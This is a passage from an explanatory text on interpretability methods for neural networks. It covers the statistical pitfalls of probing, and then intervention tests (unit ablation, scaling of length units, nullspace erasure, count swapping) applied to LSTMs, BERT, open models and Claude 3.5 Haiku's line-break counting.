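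The 5% margin is based on another null case. In "These dogs likes to jump", nothing is wrong before "likes", so a probe on "dogs" should not detect an error. Across the datasets, probes on the word before the error scored between 2.62% below and 1.65% above the null probes. When probing for a running count, the activations before the first counted item could serve the same purpose.

### Reused tokens, folds and seeds

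Scores that reuse the same examples are not independent, just as tokens from one sentence are not. When Chrupała and colleagues compared pairs of stimuli, they used each stimulus in only one pair, because a peculiarity of a recording that appeared in many pairs would affect all of those pairs' scores.

Cross-validation and repeated runs cause a similar problem. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, measured it by running their full probing procedure on pure noise, where every detection is false. They used five-fold cross-validation and repeated it with five random seeds, each of which divided the same sample into folds differently. They then applied three versions of a test that should give 5% false positives:

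| How the test treats the average of the five scores | False positives |
|---|---|
| As the average of five independent scores | 22% to 32% |
| As a single score | 7% to 11% |
| As a single score with 1.4 times the usual standard deviation | 2% to 4% |

If the five scores were independent, their average would have a standard deviation √5, or about 2.24, times smaller than that of a single score. But the five seeds reuse one sample, so a sample that happens to favour the probe favours all five runs. If the five scores were identical, a one-sided test that still divided the standard deviation by 2.24 would give 23% false positives, close to the bottom of the measured range.

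Even the second row exceeds 5% because the folds share training data, so their scores depend on one another. On the noise data, this made the standard deviation 1.17 to 1.31 times as large as the usual formula gives. Hai and Li chose a factor of 1.4 to cover the largest of these values. When they drew more examples than their pool contained, so that some appeared twice, even the adjusted test gave 12% false positives.

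The 100 runs in Li and Kim's study also overlap. When they fitted and tested a probe on the same dataset of 2,000 sentences, any two runs shared about 1,280 of their 1,600 training sentences. The t-test treats the runs as independent, so adding runs would make smaller differences significant even with no new sentences. The 5% margin guards against this, because adding runs does not increase the size of the difference.

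Repeating the probe also doesn't show how much the result would vary if someone trained the network again. The test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares 100 random networks with one trained network, so its p-value applies only to that trained network. To support a claim about how training on translation affects LSTMs in general, researchers would have to train several from different random weights and check that the position signal appears each time.

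## Testing whether the network uses the signal

Even if a position signal appears in every trained network and in no random one, the network's output may not depend on it, and only an intervention can test whether it does.

### Why a decodable property may be idle

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* tested whether networks still encode a property when it is useless for their task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers selected the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help a network with the task. They trained one group of networks on these pairs and another on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both groups for tense on separate sentences. They repeated the procedure with pairs that had only singular subjects, and again with pairs that had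 only singular objects.

These are the probing accuracies for LSTMs that process each sentence in both directions and average their states. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varied | Pretrained, property constant | Word vectors trained from scratch, property varied | From scratch, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
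| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Making the property useless changed the score by less than one point in every row. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, since scores fell sharply without them. Even then, the two groups of networks scored almost the same.

The automatic rules used to select sentences by tense agreed with the original probing labels on about 89% of sentences, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the data. A second experiment avoided this problem by using strings of a's and b's, where the task was to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. When they made the LSTM smaller, its accuracy on the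 task stayed about the same, but the probe's accuracy fell.

Spare capacity therefore seems to be part of the explanation, since ordinary training does not penalise a network for keeping information the task doesn't require. Information about position is especially likely to persist, because recurrence can supply it at every step.

### What a real count predicts

Suppose a network has to output as many items as it received. It counts up as items arrive, counts down as it produces them, and stops at zero. Each kind of intervention on this count should have a particular effect:

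| Intervention | What a real count predicts |
|---|---|
| Remove the unit by fixing its activation | The output stops at the wrong time, but other abilities survive. If the fixed value is zero, the output stops at once |
| Scale the unit once, before the output begins | The length changes in proportion, so doubling a count of 5 gives 10 items |
| Erase the direction that a probe uses | The network loses control of length, and erasing random directions does less harm |
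| Replace the count with one from another input | The network finishes with the other count, so a count of 3 gives three more items |

Scaling should have the opposite effect on a position counter that rises towards a planned length. If a researcher doubles the counter's normal value at each step, it reaches the planned length in half the steps.

Replacing a unit's value gives the most specific prediction. In the copying network of Shi and colleagues, for example, changing unit1 from −7 to −3 before the output begins should produce three letters instead of seven. Almost any damage could make the network stop at the wrong time, but it would be unlikely to make the network produce exactly three letters.

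### Removing single units

Lakretz and colleagues searched for units that an LSTM language model uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. After "The boy near the cars", the model should prefer "greets" to "greet", even though the nearest noun is plural. They set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and measured how often the model still preferred the right verb form. Only two units consistently brought accuracy down to around chance on the hardest sentences:

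| Start of the sentence | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boys near the car" | 92.0% | 48.0% | Fell by less than 10% |
| "The boy near the cars" | 87.2% | Fell by less than 10% | 54.2% |

Removing unit 776 seriously reduced accuracy only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 did so only when it was singular. General damage would probably have affected both kinds of sentence, so this pattern is good evidence that the model uses the two units to store number. The results also depended on the test sentences. On a collection of natural sentences, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988 had no comparable effect.

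In easier sentences such as "The boy greets the guy", removing any one unit made little difference because other units also carried number. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten units that tracked the number of the most recent noun, which is enough when no other noun comes between subject and verb. They compared removing all ten with removing each of 1,000 random groups of ten, and found that removing the identified units generally reduced accuracy on the easier sentences more.

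Removing units one at a time can miss a signal that the network uses but stores redundantly. Removing groups of units helps, but a researcher can test only a tiny share of the possible groups. Even if no tested removal has an effect, the network may still use the property.

The study also tested syntactic depth, which resembles a running count. The researchers removed the units with unusually large weights in their depth regression. This lowered accuracy significantly more than removing random groups of units did on four sets of sentences with a noun between subject and verb, and the result on a fifth set was borderline (p = 0.052).

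One of these units, 1150, stayed active from the subject to the verb, and then its activity dropped abruptly. Its connections push the forget gates of the two number units open and their input gates shut, so the number units hold the subject's number until the verb. This is evidence that the model uses unit 1150, but not that it uses depth. The unit's activity looks more like a marker that the verb is still to come than a count of open phrases.

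Researchers who study image classifiers often describe single units with a class-selectivity index:

selectivity = (highest class average − average over the other classes) / (highest class average + average over the other classes)

For a unit whose activations are never negative, the index runs from 0 to 1. If each position is a class, a unit that averages 0.9 at position 7 and 0.1 elsewhere has a selectivity of 0.8. Like a correlation, the index is computed from activations alone, so a high value does not show that the output depends on the unit. Lakretz and colleagues avoided this problem by first removing units to find the number units, then examining the activations of those they found.

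### Scaling length units in language models

Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, adapted the regression of Shi and colleagues to modern transformers. They had models from the Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen-2.5 families shorten sentences, and recorded activations from several parts of each layer as the models generated each token. They trained a small neural network to predict from these activations how many tokens the model had generated so far. The second layer's attention output usually gave the best predictions, with an R² of up to 0.99.

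That R² does not show that the models track length in order to control it. Transformers receive information about token order as part of their input, and every new token can attend to the fixed wording at the end of the prompt. If an attention head spreads its attention evenly over the last prompt token and the t tokens generated since, the prompt token receives 1/(t + 1) of the attention, and a nonlinear probe could work out t from that share. Moon and colleagues report no results for an untrained model or for a baseline that uses position alone, so their R² could reflect such a by-product of attention rather than a signal that training developed for length.

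Their results also suggest that R² is a poor measure of length control. The most detailed of their three prompts included the sentence's length and the number of tokens to keep. It controlled length better than a prompt without these numbers but did not consistently raise R². In Phi-3.5-mini, R² was 0.96 with no length in the prompt and 0.73 with the detailed prompt.

The scaling experiment is better evidence. The second attention layer of Llama-2-13B-Chat has 5,120 output units, which Moon and colleagues ranked by individual R². The best unit had an R² of only 0.11 with no length in the prompt and 0.38 with the detailed prompt. They multiplied the top-ranked units by a constant at every generated token, and did the same with the lowest-ranked units for comparison. For one news sentence of 22 words, the summaries had these lengths:

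| Factor | Top ten units scaled | Lowest ten units scaled |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 19 words | 7 words |
| −5 | 10 words | 7 words |
| 1 (no change) | 7 words | 7 words |
| 5 | 6 words | 7 words |
| 10 | 6 words | 7 words |

With the detailed prompt, negative factors lengthened the summaries across the test set, positive factors shortened them, and scaling the lowest-ranked units had little effect. With the other two prompts, positive factors did not shorten the summaries. Scaling units chosen on the summarisation task also changed the length of translations and story endings.

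The top units therefore influence length, but they don't behave like a complete counter. If they alone held a count that rose to a planned length of seven words, multiplying them by 5 should have ended the summary after one or two words, not six. Other signals presumably also affect when the summary ends.

The comparison with the lowest-ranked units may also make the result look stronger than it is. Multiplying a value close to zero changes it very little, whatever the unit encodes. Moon and colleagues do not report matching the two groups by the size of their activations. A fairer control would change unrelated units by the same amount as the top-ranked ones.

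Scaling the top units worked less well in models with grouped-query attention, a design in which attention heads share some of their computations. It did not effectively control length in these models until the researchers had trained them further on summarisation, even though the R² for one of them, Llama-3-8B, was 0.97 to 0.98. The original models may still have used the signal, since they may have stored it redundantly.

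The largest edits sometimes broke the text. With a factor of −10, the summary "Assailants blew up a natural gas pipeline in Egypt" became "AssBlewUpNatGasPipEgy", and another summary shrank to "S." Negative factors should have made both longer. Edits this large can push activations far outside the values they take on real inputs, where the network's behaviour is weak evidence of what the units normally do. Researchers can reduce this risk by using only values that occur on real inputs.

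### Erasing a direction

The weights w of a linear probe define a direction in activation space. Researchers can erase that direction from an activation vector h:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) × w

The probe's weighted sum of h′ is always zero, so its prediction no longer depends on the input. But another probe may still find the property in a different direction. In iterative nullspace projection, researchers train a new probe on the edited activations, erase its direction too, and repeat this until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

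Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Amnesic Probing* to test which properties BERT uses to predict words. They erased each property from the model's final layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before the edit, it did so about 94% of the time. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions erased | Word accuracy after erasure | After random erasure |
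|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The start of a phrase was easy to decode, but erasing that information did not reduce word-prediction accuracy. Erasing part of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for erasing random directions. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy was not significantly correlated with a property's importance for word prediction.

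The last row is harder to interpret. Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations are important for word prediction. But 738 directions are nearly all of the 768 in this version of BERT, and erasing random directions lowered accuracy almost as much. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict and repeated the test with 820 recorded directions, both kinds of erasure left accuracy at 4.7%.

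A network can also use a property in one layer but not in another. When the word was hidden, erasing phrase boundaries from some of the middle layers did reduce the network's accuracy at predicting it. Later layers can also restore what researchers erase. When the word was visible, erasing part of speech from any of the first seven layers lowered probe accuracy in later layers by only 6 to 13 points. If an erasure has no effect, researchers should therefore check whether the property can be decoded again in later layers.

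Erasure can also give a false positive by removing features that only correlate with the property. For example, Elazar and colleagues mention that a word's position in a sentence correlates with its grammatical role. Erasing position could therefore make the output worse by damaging information about grammar.

To check whether the erasure had removed more than the intended property, they gave the model that property as an extra input and retrained the final step. For part of speech, accuracy recovered to 97%, slightly above the original because the extra training helped. For grammatical relations, it recovered only to 74%, so the erasure had removed other information too.

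Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can pick up correlated features even when it doesn't need them. For example, suppose a classifier decides whether a sentence contains a number word such as "fifteen", and its state has two units. One unit encodes whether the sentence is long or short. The other encodes whether it contains a number word, and the classifier uses only that unit.

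| Sentences | Length unit | Number-word unit |
|---|---|---|
| Long, with a number word (common) | 1 | 1 |
| Short, without one (common) | −1 | −1 |
| Long, without one (rare) | 3 | −1 |
| Short, with one (rare) | −3 | 1 |

The length unit alone separates long sentences from short ones perfectly, but many linear probes are trained to find the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes. Here, that boundary weights both units equally, because the nearest sentences are then 1.41 away from it, instead of 1 when only the length unit is used. Erasing the probe's direction turns both common kinds of sentence into (0, 0). The classifier can no longer distinguish them, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that it had used length.

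Kumar and colleagues observed the same failure on this task. They lengthened sentences that contained number words, so that length correlated with the right answer. They trained the classifier on a subset in which length could not help, then repeatedly erased length from its state. Its accuracy eventually fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and fell faster when the correlation was stronger.

Stopping the erasure early did not solve the problem. When length and the right answer agreed in 80% of sentences, the erasure mixed the two features, and a classifier that had not used length before already depended on it by the time its accuracy dropped. Changing a sentence's length then shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%.

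Comparison with random directions does not detect this error, because random directions are unlikely to line up with the correlated feature. Researchers can reduce the risk by fitting the erasing probe to data in which position is unrelated to the task. Kumar and colleagues also recommend trying the method on a network known not to use the property. If that network's output also gets worse, the method is producing false positives.

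### Swapping counts between sequences

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested counts by replacing them. They trained GRUs, LSTMs and small transformers to receive between 1 and 20 object tokens and then produce the same number of response tokens, followed by an end marker. The training data had no labels for the count. In the main version, each object was one of three kinds, chosen at random, so the networks had to count all three kinds in the same way.

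The researchers ran a network on two sequences and copied the part of its state thought to hold the count from one run into the other. If a network with eight responses left receives a count of three, it should produce three more responses and stop. They scored a trial as correct only if every remaining token matched the prediction.

In an LSTM with 20 units, two units visibly followed the count. Copying both produced the predicted output in only 39.9% of trials, and the errors showed no consistent pattern, such as being off by one. The two units therefore did not encode the count by themselves, although they correlated with it.

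Grant and colleagues then looked for the count in combinations of units. Their method, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation of the state that gathers the count into a few directions, even if every unit contributes to them. They trained the rotation on 10,000 swaps and tested it on others. In an LSTM with 20 units, a variant that allows other linear maps found a single direction that transferred the count correctly in 82.6% of trials.

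Swaps can also help show how a network counts. It could keep one count that goes up with each object and down with each response, or it could count objects and responses separately and compare the two. In the recurrent networks trained on the main task, the results of the swaps fit the single count better. Swaps gradually became less successful as the counts, or the differences between the old and new count, got larger, so the networks appear to encode an approximate quantity rather than a perfectly discrete number.

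The results depend on how flexible the map is. When objects and responses used the same token, rotations worked poorly on the GRUs. A more general linear map succeeded in over 95% of trials for both the single count and the two separate counts. The single count is the difference between the other two, so a linear map can convert one description into the other. A flexible map therefore raises the same difficulty as a flexible probe. It can show that researchers can control the count by changing the state, but not which form of the count the network uses.

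The two-layer transformers solved the task differently. The researchers replaced the entire latest state after the first layer with one from another sequence. If that state carried a running count, the output should have followed the other sequence. Instead, transformers without position encodings recomputed the answer from all the earlier tokens at every step. Transformers with a common form of position encoding could partly rely on position, unless their training included filler tokens that broke the link between position and count. So even if a probe can read the count from a transformer's latest state, the next step may not depend on it.

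### Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, used both erasure and replacement to study a character count in Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrapped prose at fixed widths between 15 and 150 characters and studied how the model predicts where each line ends. To do this, the model has to track the number of characters since the last newline, infer the line width, and determine whether the next word will fit. Its input is a sequence of tokens, without their character lengths. By the third line, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability.

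A linear probe on the activations after an early layer predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues warn that this result does not mean the model represents the count along a single straight line. They averaged the activations at each count from 1 to 150, and the averages formed a twisting curve, or manifold. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variance among them.

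Fitting 150 distinct counts on a straight line requires either a very large range of values or very small gaps between neighbours. On a curve, neighbouring counts can be further apart without the activations growing. The model can also compare two counts by rotating one curve relative to the other, which is impossible with a single direction.

The model computes and uses the count in four stages:

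1. Several attention heads in the first layer attend to the last newline for a certain number of tokens, then spread their attention over recent tokens. This gives a rough count of tokens, which each head converts to characters at about four per token and adjusts for unusually long or short tokens.
2. The heads' outputs add up to the curve. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers with 0.97.
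3. Other heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with slightly larger line widths. They therefore attend strongly to the previous newline when the line is nearly full. Heads with different offsets together give the number of characters remaining.
4. Later layers combine the characters remaining with the length of the likely next word. The two quantities lie in almost perpendicular directions, so a simple linear boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

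In one of several tests of this account, the researchers erased the directions that carried the count and compared the result with erasing the same number of random directions. Erasing the count directions had a large effect on the model's predictions only when the next token was a newline. General damage to the model would have affected its predictions of other tokens as well.

They also replaced the count on a prompt whose current line had 42 characters:

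new activation = old activation − average activation at 42 + average activation at the new count

The next word and its full stop needed ten characters, so they would not fit on a 50-character line. If the model uses the count, lowering it to 40 or below should make a line break less likely, because the word would then fit. Changing only the six directions of the curve changed the model's line-break prediction. This edit substitutes averages from real text, so it is less likely than multiplication by −10 to produce an abnormal state. A similar replacement of the number of characters remaining also changed the prediction.

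The last test changed the text instead of the activations. In records of code changes, the symbols "@@" can mark a place where counting should restart, and some of the counting heads attend to them. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line. The heads then attended to "@@" as well as the newline, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly.

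Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect. Strings that distracted the counting heads more also tended to disrupt the line break more, as the proposed mechanism predicts. The study did not establish how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same signal in openly available models, using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. The stronger models had similar smooth curves, although the count was easiest to decode in later layers than in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Decoding accuracy did not always match performance:

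| Model | Best probe R² | Correct line breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.744 | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.724 | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.852 | 62.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.868 | 77.9% |

The count was slightly easier to decode from the smaller Pythia model, but the larger one placed far more line breaks correctly. The smaller model may use the count less, or it may be worse at predicting the next word and therefore whether it will fit on the line. T-Tech did not change any activations, so the results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

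The fixed width also prevents a linear probe from distinguishing the number so far from the number remaining, as the 300-item sequences did in the recall task. Gurnee and colleagues separated the two by varying the width.
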